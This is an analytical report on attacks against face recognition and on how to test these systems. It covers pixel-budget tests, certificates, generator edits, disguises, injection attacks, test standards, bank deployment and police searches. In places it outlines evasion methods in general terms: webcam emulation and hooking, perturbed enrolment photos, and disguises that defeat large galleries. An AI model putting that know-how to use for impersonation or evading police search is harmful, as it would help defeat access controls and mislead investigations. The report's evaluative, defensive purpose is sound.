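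In attacks on 5,000 faces, PGD reduced accuracy to 84.9% for an ArcFace model and to 76.9% and 71.0% for two FaceNet models. A second attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, succeeded within the perturbation limits on only 3, 10 and 13 of the faces. Testers who ran only the second attack would have reported robust accuracy above 99.7% for all three models.

The researchers then applied randomised smoothing to the generator settings for 500 identities, using 10,000 samples to bound each probability. They describe the certified accuracy within the limits as "remarkably low" and conclude that stronger attacks could fool the recognisers.

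A low certified lower bound on robust accuracy may mean that the attacks missed many failures, or that the bound is loose. The certificates also apply to the smoothed recognisers, whereas the attacks targeted the original ones. The certificates therefore do not establish whether the true robust accuracy of the original recognisers is close to the PGD figures or far below them.

### When a certificate is wrong

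Errors in the software that computes a certificate can make the certificate wrong. Many programs estimate L with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. For example, if L is 1.0 but the program stops at 0.8, it reports a radius of 0.50 when the correct radius is 0.40. Methods that approach L from above avoid this error. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flaws in one certifier led it to certify 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius.

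The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can make a certificate false. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from a formally verified certifier that computed without rounding. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, the search found some at radii of about two millionths or less. It found none for test images at the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

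The results were worse when Murray tampered with the networks by adding a huge constant inside them and subtracting its effect later. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But a standard 32-bit number near one million can change only in steps of 0.0625, so adding 1,000,000 to 0.03 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives 0.

Tampering lowered a digit classifier's accuracy only slightly, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, but Murray found that 24 of these certificates (0.25%) were false. For tampered classifiers of clothing and object photographs, the rates of false certificates were 2.5% and 7.9%. The true rates may be higher, since the search for counterexamples may have missed some.

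Murray's solution is to calculate how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the radius, and to require a gap between the scores large enough to cover that movement as well. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had disproved and took milliseconds per image. So far it has worked only on small networks of a simple type. Until it works on face recognisers, a buyer who gets both a network and its certificates from the same vendor has to trust that nobody has tampered with the weights.

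Certified networks are becoming larger. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends 1-Lipschitz designs to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. Vision transformers remain difficult to certify because standard attention, their central operation, has no Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They also report that each doubling of the training data raises certified accuracy on small object photographs by about 5%.

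### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a recogniser wrongly matches two strangers with a certified radius of 0.58, it will keep matching them after any change to the image smaller than that radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the system also gets right.

The proof for a face recogniser covers only changes to the recogniser's input, the aligned crop. An attacker usually alters the photograph before detection and alignment, and a small change at that stage can move the landmarks and produce a different crop. Suppose the crop shifts by one pixel and neighbouring pixel values typically differ by five brightness steps. The recogniser's input then changes by an ℓ2 distance of about 3.8, more than six times the radius of 0.58, although the change to the original photograph may have been much smaller.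 A guarantee for the whole system would also have to bound how far an attacker can move the detector's box and landmarks.

A certificate does not cover changes outside its norm and radius. An ℓ2 radius of 0.58 is too small to cover changing a single pixel from black to white, so it gives no protection against a pair of glasses. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* describes generated faces that look clearly different from a target person but still match them. A certificate for small changes to the target's photograph does not rule out such faces.

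## Image changes that a pixel budget does not cover

Glasses, a new beard or a turn of the head change a photograph far more than the usual pixel budgets allow. Suppose a pair of frames covers 5% of a 112 × 112 colour image and changes the pixel values there by half the brightness range. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is 0.5, or about 128/255. The frames cover about 627 pixels with 1,881 values, so the ℓ2 norm is 0.5 × √1,881, or about 22. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 6.1 across the whole image.

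Changes that people hardly notice can also exceed the budget. If dark hair of brightness 30 meets a forehead of brightness 200, shifting the photograph sideways by one pixel changes values along the hairline by 170, more than 20 times a budget of 8/255. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) cites evidence that image classifiers trained to resist ℓ∞ changes still fail on small rotations and shifts. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that ℓp norms are a poor measure of whether two images look alike to people.

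### Whether real attackers work within a budget

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues object to treating bounded tests as evidence of security. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assume roughly the same setup, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable and found no convincing example.

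One example is a site that bans certain people. Cameras compare visitors with a list of banned faces, while guards who do not know those faces watch for suspicious behaviour. The banned group only needs to get one member inside, so it can choose who goes and what disguise to use. The disguise has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face, but it does not have to match any earlier photograph pixel by pixel.

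Gilmer and colleagues think an attacker who must pass as a particular authorised person at a checkpoint would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with glasses that fool only the software. A guard might compare the visitor with the matched photograph, and the prosthetic could fool the guard too. Someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything, because no guard is watching.

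They also doubt that bounded robustness is worth having if it makes a system worse at its ordinary task. Their example is a road sign classifier, but the same doubt applies to the adversarially trained face recognisers that Yang and colleagues tested, which were less accurate than normally trained ones on unaltered image pairs.

The objection is weaker when the attacker submits a file and so controls every pixel. *StyleAT* cites social media uploads and remote customer checks as cases where images come from devices outside the operator's control. Bounded tests are also easier to repeat than physical ones, because two laboratories can apply the same budget to the same files, whereas two people wearing the same glasses will stand and move differently. A gradient-based attack also searches for the worst case within its budget, which testing a few disguises cannot do. Gilmer and colleagues accept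 that there may be good reasons unrelated to security for studying bounded changes.

How far a bounded result applies to a real attacker depends on which images that attacker can produce. Let B be the set of images within the budget, and A the set the attacker can produce. If A includes all of B, then

robust accuracy over A ≤ robust accuracy over B

because the attacker can use every damaging image in B and may find others. Someone who uploads files can produce everything in B and much more. If a recogniser fails at 2/255, it will therefore also fail against an uploader who knows the model as well as the testers did. If it withstands 2/255, it may still fail against a larger or different change. A person in front of a camera cannot produce most of the images in B, so for that attacker the inequality need not hold in either direction.

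### Edits of age, pose and expression

*StyleAT* (September 2026) keeps the idea of a budget but applies it inside an image generator. The generator, StyleGAN3, turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture of a face. The researchers find a code l that reproduces a given photograph, then fine-tune the generator to keep the person's identity when they edit the picture. Their attack, BoundStyle, searches for the change δ to the code that minimises

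sim(F(C(G(l + δ))), F(C(x_e))), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β

G is the generator, C is the front end, F is the recogniser, x_e is another photograph of the same person, and sim is the similarity between the two embeddings. The search takes 30 gradient steps from a random start, much like PGD. It can change many pixels by large amounts, but only in ways that the generator can produce. The most common edits made people look older or younger, turned the head, or changed the lighting, the nose or the width of the face.

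The researchers attacked seven recognisers with full access to each, using same-person pairs from LFW and VGG-Face and a threshold that gave 1% false matches. They also asked 181 people to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each participant saw 20 same-person pairs, some with an edited photograph, and 10 pairs of different people. The table gives the share of same-person pairs accepted, averaged over the seven recognisers.

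| Edit budget β | Recognisers, LFW | Recognisers, VGG-Face | People, both collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.2% | 99.0% | about 85% |
| 1 | 93.1% | 81.3% | 64.8% |
| 1.5 | 86.0% | 72.6% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 74.1% | 59.7% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 45.8% | 37.1% | 33.2% |

The RepVGG recogniser had the lowest result, falling from 100% to 32.0% on VGG-Face at the largest budget. But at that budget, people accepted only a third of the same-person pairs. Many of the edited faces no longer looked like the same person, so a recogniser that rejected them was not clearly making a mistake. The researchers describe the largest budget as a stress test, not a realistic scenario.

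Smaller budgets have the same problem to a lesser degree. At β = 1, acceptance by people had already fallen by about 20 points, more than the recognisers' average fall on either collection. Human acceptance is also an imperfect measure of preserved identity, since people rejected about 15% of the unedited pairs. Testers could separate recogniser errors from apparent changes in identity by counting a recogniser's rejection as a failure only if most people still accept the edited pair.

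BoundStyle edits made for one recogniser usually worked on others. Their success rate on other recognisers averaged 76% of the rate on the original target for LFW and 86% for VGG-Face. For DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that uses a different kind of generator, the figures were 43% and 68%. Keeping the recogniser secret would therefore offer little protection against BoundStyle. The edits may transfer partly because some of them actually make a person look different, which would lower the similarity on any good recogniser.

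### Defending against edits

The researchers trained two recognisers on faces edited with a faster three-step version of BoundStyle. They report that this raised robust accuracy against BoundStyle by up to 28.6 points, while JPEG compression and other defences not built for such edits raised it by at most 6.0 points.

When the attacker had full access to the defended recogniser, the paper's own defence raised accuracy by at most 15.3 percentage points. Where accuracy had fallen to 32.0%, the defence raised it to only 35.7%.

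The training in the same experiments also included pixel attacks with a budget of 24/255, which gives some evidence on whether resistance to pixel noise helps against edits. Including these attacks changed one recogniser's accuracy against BoundStyle by no more than about 1.2 points in either direction, but raised its accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points. DiffPrivate seems to add faint pixel noise to its visible edits, which would explain the difference.

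*StyleAT* concludes that ℓ∞ robustness does not extend to large edits of a face's appearance. The evidence is indirect, because both versions of the recogniser had also trained on edited faces. A recogniser trained on pixel attacks alone would be a better test.

### Accessories, make-up and printed patterns

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known physical attack on face recognition, which used printed glasses. According to Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition*, two wearers each passed as a specific other person 87.87% of the time on the researchers' own system. The article also reports a 100% success rate against the commercial service Face++. These results show that the attack was possible, but they are too old to estimate how often it would work now.

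Tong and colleagues tested glasses, stickers and face masks by drawing them onto photographs. A drawn accessory avoids printing errors, changing light and camera noise, so the best drawn pattern should fool the recogniser at least as often as the best real one. Robustness to drawn accessories is therefore a lower bound on robustness to real ones, if the search finds the most damaging pattern. In earlier work, training on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles had improved one recogniser's robustness to glasses by 80%, but Tong and colleagues report that this defence failed against patterned face masks.

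Disguises can also work without any calculation. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) asked product designers how they would avoid recognition, then filmed 39 people walking towards a camera at a mock access gate. The disguises included safety goggles, a hat that lit the face and three patterned snoods (fabric tubes pulled up over the face). The software named whichever person it recognised in the most video frames. The table shows how often it named the 22 white participants correctly.

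| Disguise | Best 2023 setup | Best 2024 setup | One 2024 setup, gallery of 39 | Same setup, 3,000 people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Snood A | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
| Snood B | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood C | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |
| Goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Lit hat | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |

Newer recognisers performed much better on the snoods and goggles, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers enlarged the gallery. A few visible features may be enough to pick out one person from 39 but not from 3,000. A test with a small gallery can therefore overstate a recogniser's robustness.

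The first two columns are also optimistic because they use whichever setup did best for each disguise, while a real operator would have to choose one in advance. With 22 people, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±21 points, so only the large differences are informative.

The effect of a disguise may also depend on skin colour. In the 2023 test, the lit hat lowered the best accuracy from 100% to 55% for white participants and from 88% to 75% for Black participants. Petrelli and colleagues write that the light made Black participants easier to recognise, but in these figures the accuracy for that group fell slightly. The group had only eight people, so the fall amounts to one person.

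Most of the make-up designs failed in early laboratory tests, although digitally applied make-up had succeeded in earlier research. The researchers suggest that the earlier make-up worked because it was computed to exploit weaknesses in the recogniser. They conclude that digital attacks work well but do not capture the complexity of live recognition. In a first test with 14 people, two recognisers identified every undisguised person at the gate, and their accuracy stayed above 70% in seven of the ten disguise conditions. In a corridor and a hall, where the lighting or camera angle was worse, accuracy with a disguise rarely exceeded 70%.

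Ordinary clothing can cause failures even when the wearer is not trying to avoid recognition. Kilpatrick (2020), in *Masks Cause Major Facial Recognition Problems*, reports that the security research group IPVM tested four systems. Medical masks lowered match confidence by more than 50 points, and in most cases the systems did not recognise the wearer. Vendors have had years since then to adapt to masks, so a buyer would need a current test.

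### Glasses sold to block face recognition

Some shops sell glasses with a coating that blocks infrared light, which certain face recognition cameras use. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses* (2026) describes a test in which such glasses defeated none of five video surveillance systems and did no better than $25 sunglasses. CaraComp says the glasses did reduce matches by about 90% under infrared light. CaraComp sells face recognition software and did not run the test, which was originally reported by IPVM.

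The accounts disagree about whether the glasses block Apple's Face ID, which uses infrared light to unlock a phone. 404 Media's *Zenni's Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses Are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reports that its testers could not unlock an iPhone with Face ID while wearing Zenni's glasses. CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026), published two months earlier, states that Face ID still recognised the wearer. 404 Media's first-hand test is better evidence than a vendor's retelling, though the two tests may have used different glasses or phone settings. 404 Media also warns that an ordinary daylight photograph of the wearer would probably still produce a match.

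Some glasses black out the eyes in an infrared image but may look like ordinary glasses in a normal photograph. A pixel budget cannot describe them because their effect depends on the camera.

### Where a pixel-budget result applies

| Kind of change | Value of a pixel-budget result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes to an uploaded file, within the tested budget | Direct evidence | The attacker and the testers can make the same changes. |
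| Larger pixel changes to an uploaded file | Partial evidence | A system that fails at a small budget also fails at a larger one, but one that passes may not. |
| Edits of age, pose or expression that also add pixel noise | Partial evidence | Training on pixel attacks helped against DiffPrivate. |
| Edits of age, pose or expression without pixel noise | Almost no evidence | Training on pixel attacks made hardly any difference against BoundStyle. |
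| Small shifts and rotations | No evidence | Classifiers trained to resist pixel changes can still fail on them. |
| Printed patterns on glasses, stickers or masks | No evidence | The changes are large, cover a small area and have to survive the camera. |
| Ordinary masks, goggles, snoods and make-up | No evidence | They hide or alter parts of the face by more than the budget allows. |
| Infrared-blocking lenses | No evidence | The effect depends on the type of camera. |
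| A photograph, mask or injected video of another person | No evidence | These need presentation-attack and injection-attack tests. |

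## What the measurements mean for access control

In an epsilon-bounded test, the attacker can change every pixel value the system receives. Whether a real attacker can do this depends on who owns the camera and its connection to the system. At doors, on phones and in remote identity checks, the main danger is impersonation, because a false match lets a stranger in, while dodging usually keeps the attacker out.

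### Who controls the image

The draft ISO standard *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) distinguishes presentation attacks from injection attacks. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a mask, a printed photograph or a screen. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's image before the system computes the embedding, which, unlike a presentation attack, lets them set exact pixel values.

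At a staffed gate, the operator owns the camera and a guard can see what people hold up to it. Attackers control only their own appearance, and the lens, lighting and sensor determine the pixel values. To inject an image, they would have to get access to the link between the camera and the recogniser, perhaps with an insider's help. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that border systems could become more exposed to injection as they rely more on digital transmission.

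At an unattended door, an attacker can hold up a photograph or a screen and try repeatedly. The picture passes through the camera, which changes its size, position and brightness. A shift of half a pixel can be enough to spoil an attack, and a camera usually causes much larger shifts. An attacker can design a perturbation to survive them, though the perturbation will probably have to be larger.

A thief with a locked phone would have to alter its software to inject an image, and someone who can do that may not need to fool the face check.

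In a remote identity check, the person being checked supplies the camera. The ISO draft lists several ways to exploit this, including video capture cards, phone emulators and programs that imitate a webcam. Another is hooking, in which a program intercepts an app's request for camera data and returns a different image. Injecting images is easier on a computer than on a phone, where the attacker may need to bypass the operating system's restrictions and analyse the app's code.

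| Setting | What the attacker controls | Can they deliver exact pixel values? |
|---|---|---|
| Staffed gate | Their own appearance | No, unless they reach the link behind the camera |
| Unattended door | Their appearance and anything they hold up | No, unless they reach the link behind the camera |
| Locked phone | Their appearance and anything they hold up | No, unless they can alter the phone's software |
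| Remote check on the user's own device | The photograph or video stream | Yes, although the app may then compress or resize it |

An attacker who can inject images may not need a small perturbation. If no person looks at the picture, the attacker can more simply inject a photograph or deepfake video of the victim, and the ISO draft rates face photographs as easy to obtain. Even a perfectly robust recogniser would accept a real photograph, because it does show the victim.

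Small perturbations are more useful to an attacker when the image also has to look like them, such as when a clerk checks it at sign-up. The ISO draft describes an attacker who enrols a morph of several faces so that several people can use one account. A perturbed photograph might serve the same purpose if it looked like the applicant to the clerk but matched an accomplice, who could then use a staffed gate without a disguise. A buyer who has ruled out injection at the gate still needs to ask where the reference photographs come from.

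### Choosing a threshold under attack

A higher match threshold makes impersonation harder, but it also makes dodging easier and rejects more genuine users. These effects can differ greatly in size.

Suppose similarity scores follow a bell curve with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.08 when two images show different people, and one with mean 0.65 and standard deviation 0.12 when they show the same person. The last two columns give how much an attacker with an average starting score must change the similarity.

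| Match threshold | False match rate | Genuine users rejected | Rise needed to impersonate | Fall needed to dodge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 in 1,100 | 0.2% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 1 in 160,000 | 1.9% | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 110 million | 10.6% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

A strict threshold protects well against chance matches but poorly against an attacker who knows the model. Raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 makes false matches about 150 times rarer, while the impersonator has to raise the score only 1.4 times as far. If similarity rises roughly in proportion to the pixel change, the pixel change needed also grows about 1.4 times. An undefended recogniser that fails at one brightness step, as many did in Yang and colleagues' white-box tests, would then fail at about 1.4 steps.

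Attackers can also start from a higher similarity score by targeting the person they most resemble. If a door compares each visitor with 1,000 staff photographs, a stranger's best match in this example would typically score about 0.31, assuming independent scores. At a threshold of 0.40, the stranger would need to raise that score by only 0.09, compared with 0.35 for a typical single photograph. If visitors must first present a badge, the door compares them only with the badge's owner, so an attacker would have to steal the badge of someone who looks similar to get the same advantage.

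Dodging is a security problem when a service searches its existing customers to stop people from opening second accounts. A stricter threshold helps the attacker because a missed match lets the second account through. Such a service may need a lower threshold for the duplicate search than for the identity check, and it must set both thresholds using its own front end and the type of photograph it handles.

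### Repeated attempts

An attack that rarely works can still be dangerous if the attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who can make five attempts has about a 9.6% chance of getting in (1 − 0.98⁵). With 35 attempts, the chance passes 50%.

Real attempts may not be independent. If an attacker sends the same file five times, the software will normally compute the same score each time, and the chance of success stays at 2%. The 2% could also be an average over customers. If the attack always works against one customer in 50 and never against the others, repeating it on the same account doesn't help, but the attacker can try another account.

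Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than the formula predicts if the app displays a score or explains why it rejected an image, because the attacker can use that feedback to improve the next one. If the chance of success doubled with each attempt, from 2% on the first to 32% on the fifth, the attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

Averages over different types of attack cause a similar problem. ISO's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the main standard for testing defences against masks and other fakes, gives an example with ten types of fake. The first system detects every fake of nine types but none of the tenth, so it misses 10% overall. The second misses 15% of every type. An attacker who tries five different types at random has a 50% chance of defeating the first system, and a 56% chance of defeating the second at least once in five independent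 attempts. But once attackers learn that the first system misses the tenth type, they can defeat it every time.

Limiting the number of attempts reduces these risks. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, adopted a limit of five attempts in 2017, according to the change log in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021). Its later *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) has a separate section on rate limits for remote face checks.

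Limiting the number of attempts on each account protects an individual customer better than it protects the whole service. An attacker who makes five independent attempts on each of 1,000 accounts, with a 2% chance of success each time, would get into about 96 of them. Injection makes this practical because software can repeat it many times. The service therefore also needs limits on each device and network connection, and a way to detect many similar failures across accounts. Even then, attackers may be able to practise as often as they like on their own copy of the app.

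A low limit on attempts can lock out genuine users. Someone with an old or poor reference photograph may fail all five attempts because of it, and an attacker can deliberately lock a customer out.

### What the test standards measure

The presentation-attack standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers attacks at the camera. Testers report results separately for each type of fake. If they test only the detector, they report the share of fakes it mistakes for real people and the share of real people it mistakes for fakes. If they test the whole system, they report how often it accepts an impostor. They can add the false rejection rate at the same threshold to get a single figure, which prevents a vendor from scoring well by rejecting nearly everyone. The sum treats both errors as equally serious, but a bank may consider one worse than the other.

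ISO published the current edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3, its standard for testing how well biometric systems detect fakes presented to the sensor, in January 2023. The standard does not cover attacks on an image after the camera captures it, such as exact changes to a file, or assess the security of the whole system. ISO cautions that another laboratory may not reproduce the error rates, because they depend on the tester's skill and choice of fakes.

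Injection attacks have a separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099. CEN first published it in November 2024 as *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). National editions carry different years, and the Swedish one, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), is currently valid. The planned international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European text. ISO lists it as a working draft. Its planned publication date is 2027, according to a sponsored article about a test laboratory, Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). ISO has also registered a project on testing deepfake detection.

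None of these documents calls for an ε-bounded test in its stated scope, and the April 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 25456 specifies no norm or budget. The draft covers images that an attacker has modified to impersonate someone, so a laboratory could include adversarial perturbations among its attacks but does not have to.

Under the draft, a "substantial" evaluation takes 25 working days and includes at least ten types of false image and two injection methods. The laboratory scores a successful attack by the time, skill, information and equipment it needs. For example, a specialist might take six days to find a way to inject a perturbed selfie, which a moderately skilled person could then repeat within a day. With public information, ordinary equipment and no supervision or attempt limit, this attack would score 13 points, or 19 if it also required the vendor's closely guarded model. A system at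 the substantial level has to resist attacks of up to 39 points, so either version would make it fail if the laboratory tried it.

However, a pass is weak evidence that the recogniser is robust. If the laboratory cannot get any injection method to work in the time available, it does not have to make any false images. The product may then pass because it blocks fake webcams, even if its recogniser would accept a face with changes of one brightness step.

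The draft's pass rule can also miss attacks that rarely work. A system fails if an attack at or below the relevant level succeeds and the laboratory can reproduce it. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time and the laboratory makes 50 independent attempts, the chance of seeing two or more successes is only 26%. The laboratory is testing for a reliable attack, but a buyer with thousands of customers also needs to know how often attacks succeed.

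The draft also requires at least 300 legitimate transactions and recommends that the system reject no more than 15% of them. This ceiling is three times the 5% that NIST recommends for face login. A vendor could use a strict threshold to pass the test and a looser one for customers, so the buyer should check that the two thresholds match.

Officially recognised European trust service providers, which offer services such as legally binding electronic signatures, must complete biometric tests by the end of 2026, according to Singal (2026) in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*. The tests cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching performance. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion* reports that government agencies consider the standards unfinished and want more technical detail in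 CEN/TS 18099.

### A test plan for buyers

The following example plan is for a bank that wants to open accounts remotely. It adds a pixel-budget test to the presentation and injection tests.

1. Define the threat. The bank might assume that the attacker has the victim's photograph, a computer and several weeks, but no access to the recogniser. Kilany and Mahfouz consider white-box access uncommon because vendors seldom release their models. This is less reassuring if the recogniser runs inside the app, where an attacker may be able to extract it, or uses a public network.
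2. Choose the norm and budgets. The bank could test impersonation with ℓ∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255, applied to the photograph as the customer would send it. ℓ2 changes, accessories and edits of age or pose need their own tests.
3. Fix the match threshold. The vendor should use the live threshold in every test and report the true and false match rates on photographs like the bank's own.
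4. Test the full pipeline. A trial counts as a successful attack only if the image passes the quality checks and attack detection and then matches the target. If possible, the bank should also commission a white-box test of the recogniser alone, which estimates the damage if the other defences fail.
5. Count whole sequences of attempts. If the service allows five attempts, each trial should consist of up to five, and the attacker should be free to change the image after each rejection. The result then includes any dependence between attempts.
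6. Set the acceptance limit before testing, and run enough trials to check it.
7. Repeat the tests after any change to the recogniser, front end or threshold.

The number of trials needed depends on the highest attack success rate the bank will accept. If no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show that fewer than 0.1% of five-attempt sequences succeed, the bank needs about 3,000 sequences without a success, or about 4,750 if one succeeds. The trials should cover many different attackers and targets, since 3,000 trials on ten people provide little evidence about everyone else.

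A public comment submitted to NIST (2020) proposed limiting the success rate of known presentation attacks to 0.1%, with no more than 5% of genuine users rejected and at least 1,000 tests. The limit is sensible, but 1,000 tests are too few to confirm it, because even if every attack fails, they show only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. The comment also criticised a 10% limit in NIST's guidelines at the time as far too high. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 41% of the time.

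Software can run thousands of trials on image files, but a laboratory cannot easily do this with masks. If a door's face recognition system rejected all 300 presentations of each type of fake, this would show that each type works less than about 1% of the time. At a 1% success rate, at least one of five independent attempts would still succeed 4.9% of the time, so an unattended door to a sensitive area needs a badge or PIN as well.

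| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| An injected image repeatedly passes the full remote check | Stop deployment until the vendor fixes the weakness, because an attacker could repeat it on many accounts. |
| Injection fails, but perturbed images sent directly to the recogniser exceed the limit in a transfer test | Require a second factor, because one new injection method would expose the recogniser. |
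| Only the white-box test fails, at 1/255 or 2/255 | Expect this from an ordinary recogniser. Keep the model off users' devices and do not let a face match alone authorise anything valuable. |
| Masks or photographs exceed the limit at an unattended door | Add a badge or PIN, or post a guard. Stop deployment if none of these is possible. |
| The system meets the attack limit but rejects too many genuine users | Do not lower the threshold without repeating the attack tests. |

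A second factor helps most if it fails for different reasons than the face check. If an attacker has a 9.6% chance of passing the face check and an independent 1% chance of obtaining the customer's security key, the chance of both is about 0.1%. If the attacker has stolen the customer's phone, a code sent to that phone adds almost no protection.

When an applicant first signs up, the bank has not yet issued a key or registered a phone, but it could read the electronic chip in the applicant's passport. The government agencies describe this as more secure, although some countries restrict it by law. The chip supplies a trustworthy reference photograph, so an attacker cannot enroll a perturbed one. The bank still has to check that the live image comes from a real camera, since someone with a stolen passport could inject a video of its owner.

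## What the measurements mean for police use

Police often use face recognition to find people who don't want to be found, so attacks that avoid a match matter more in police work than in controlling entry to a building. A false match also does a different kind of harm, because it can bring an innocent person under suspicion. How far the results of an epsilon-bounded test apply depends on where the police get their images.

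### Live cameras and recorded images

A live face recognition system compares passers-by with a watchlist while they are still near the camera. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales using live systems in March 2026. The police own the camera and choose the watchlist photographs, so people in the street control only their own appearance, as they do at a staffed gate.

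A retrospective search starts from an existing image. The UK government guide *Police use of facial recognition* lists CCTV, mobile phones, dashcams, doorbells and social media as sources. UK officers compare the image with custody photographs in the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records according to POST. The NYPD's policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), describes a gallery of arrest and parole photographs. In both places the police hold the gallery, so an outsider could alter its files only by breaking into the database.

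| Source of the probe | Who could set exact pixel values? | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Live police camera | Nobody outside the police, without access to the system | Officers miss a wanted person or stop the wrong one |
| CCTV or doorbell recording | The camera's owner, or someone who gets into the recording | The police lose a lead or suspect a stranger |
| Suspect's own social media picture | The suspect, before posting it | The police lose a lead |
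| Picture sent in by a witness or accuser | The sender | The police suspect a stranger, or someone the sender chose |

The last row describes impersonation in police use. Someone could try to frame another person by submitting a picture altered to match that person's custody photograph. This would work only if that person were already in the gallery and the operator who checks the match accepted the altered face.

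In the third row, the suspect can make precise changes to the picture, but the website may compress it and an officer may save it as a screenshot. These steps can weaken a perturbation, as the front end does. The suspect also rarely has a copy of the police software, so a transfer test is closer to this situation than a white-box test.

### Why a large gallery makes dodging easier

If search software returns a list of fixed length, a suspect can evade it when enough strangers' photographs score higher than the suspect's own, even if the suspect's score stays above a given threshold. A larger gallery makes this easier because it contains more strangers who look similar.

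Suppose, as in the earlier door example, that scores between pictures of different people follow a bell curve with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.08, and that a suspect's unaltered picture scores 0.65 against their own custody photograph. The software shows the 20 highest-scoring candidates.

| Gallery size | Score of the 20th most similar stranger | Fall needed to drop off the list |
|---|---|---|
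| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 16.5 million | 0.43 | 0.22 |

For a search to miss the suspect, the suspect's score needs to fall only half as far in the national gallery as in the smallest one. Real scores may not follow a bell curve so far from the average, so these figures are only illustrative. Petrelli and colleagues saw a similar effect with physical disguises. Robustness measured on pairs of photographs or a small gallery can therefore make a national search look safer than it is.

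### Why an accuracy drop is not an operational error rate

A robustness test alters every probe, but in police work probably only a few probes have been altered on purpose. Suppose a force runs 10,000 searches for people who are all in its gallery. If the system misses 5% of people when their images are unaltered, the force would lose 500 leads without any attack. If 1% of the probes are altered and 60% of those evade a match, the force loses 60 leads to the attack.

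The overall miss rate is

(1 − a) × m + a × s

where a is the share of altered probes, m is the ordinary miss rate and s is the share of altered probes that evade a match.

| Share of probes altered | Leads lost on altered probes | Leads lost on other probes | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 6 | about 500 | 5.1% |
| 1% | 60 | 495 | 5.6% |
| 10% | 600 | 450 | 10.5% |

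If 1% of probes are altered and a laboratory has reported a 60% attack success rate, the system's overall miss rate would rise by about half a percentage point. The two kinds of loss are equal when about 7.7% of probes are altered.

An average over all searches can also hide a serious problem in one type of case. If a fraud unit runs 200 of the 10,000 searches and half of its probes are altered, it loses the same 60 leads from the 100 altered probes and five from the other 100, a miss rate of 32.5%.

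Police can't tell from ordinary search records what share of their probe images were altered, because a successful dodge produces an empty result or a list of other people, just as a search does when the person is not in the gallery. A force could instead check a sample of its probes for signs of tampering, starting with pictures from suspects or anonymous senders.

Police may lose more leads to poor photographs than to attacks. Computer Weekly reported that a review of Police Scotland's searches found "a sizeable portion" of custody images were unsearchable in the national database. Police Scotland blamed a software fault that saved the pictures below the recommended minimum size. If 2% of the people in the example had such a photograph, the force would lose 200 leads, more than three times as many as it lost to altered probes.

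### How laboratories test police systems

NIST runs vendors' software on large collections of ordinary photographs, such as mugshots and border images, and measures errors in one-to-one matching and one-to-many search. These evaluations do not include ε-bounded attacks. NIST's facial analysis programme tests how well software detects morphs and presentation attacks, but it does not measure how recognition accuracy falls as the allowed pixel changes grow.

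NPL tests algorithms for the UK police. The government page *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* describes its test of a search algorithm from the vendor Cognitec. NPL examined the algorithm's accuracy and its equitability, meaning whether errors fall evenly on different groups of people. Neither measures robustness to adversarial images.

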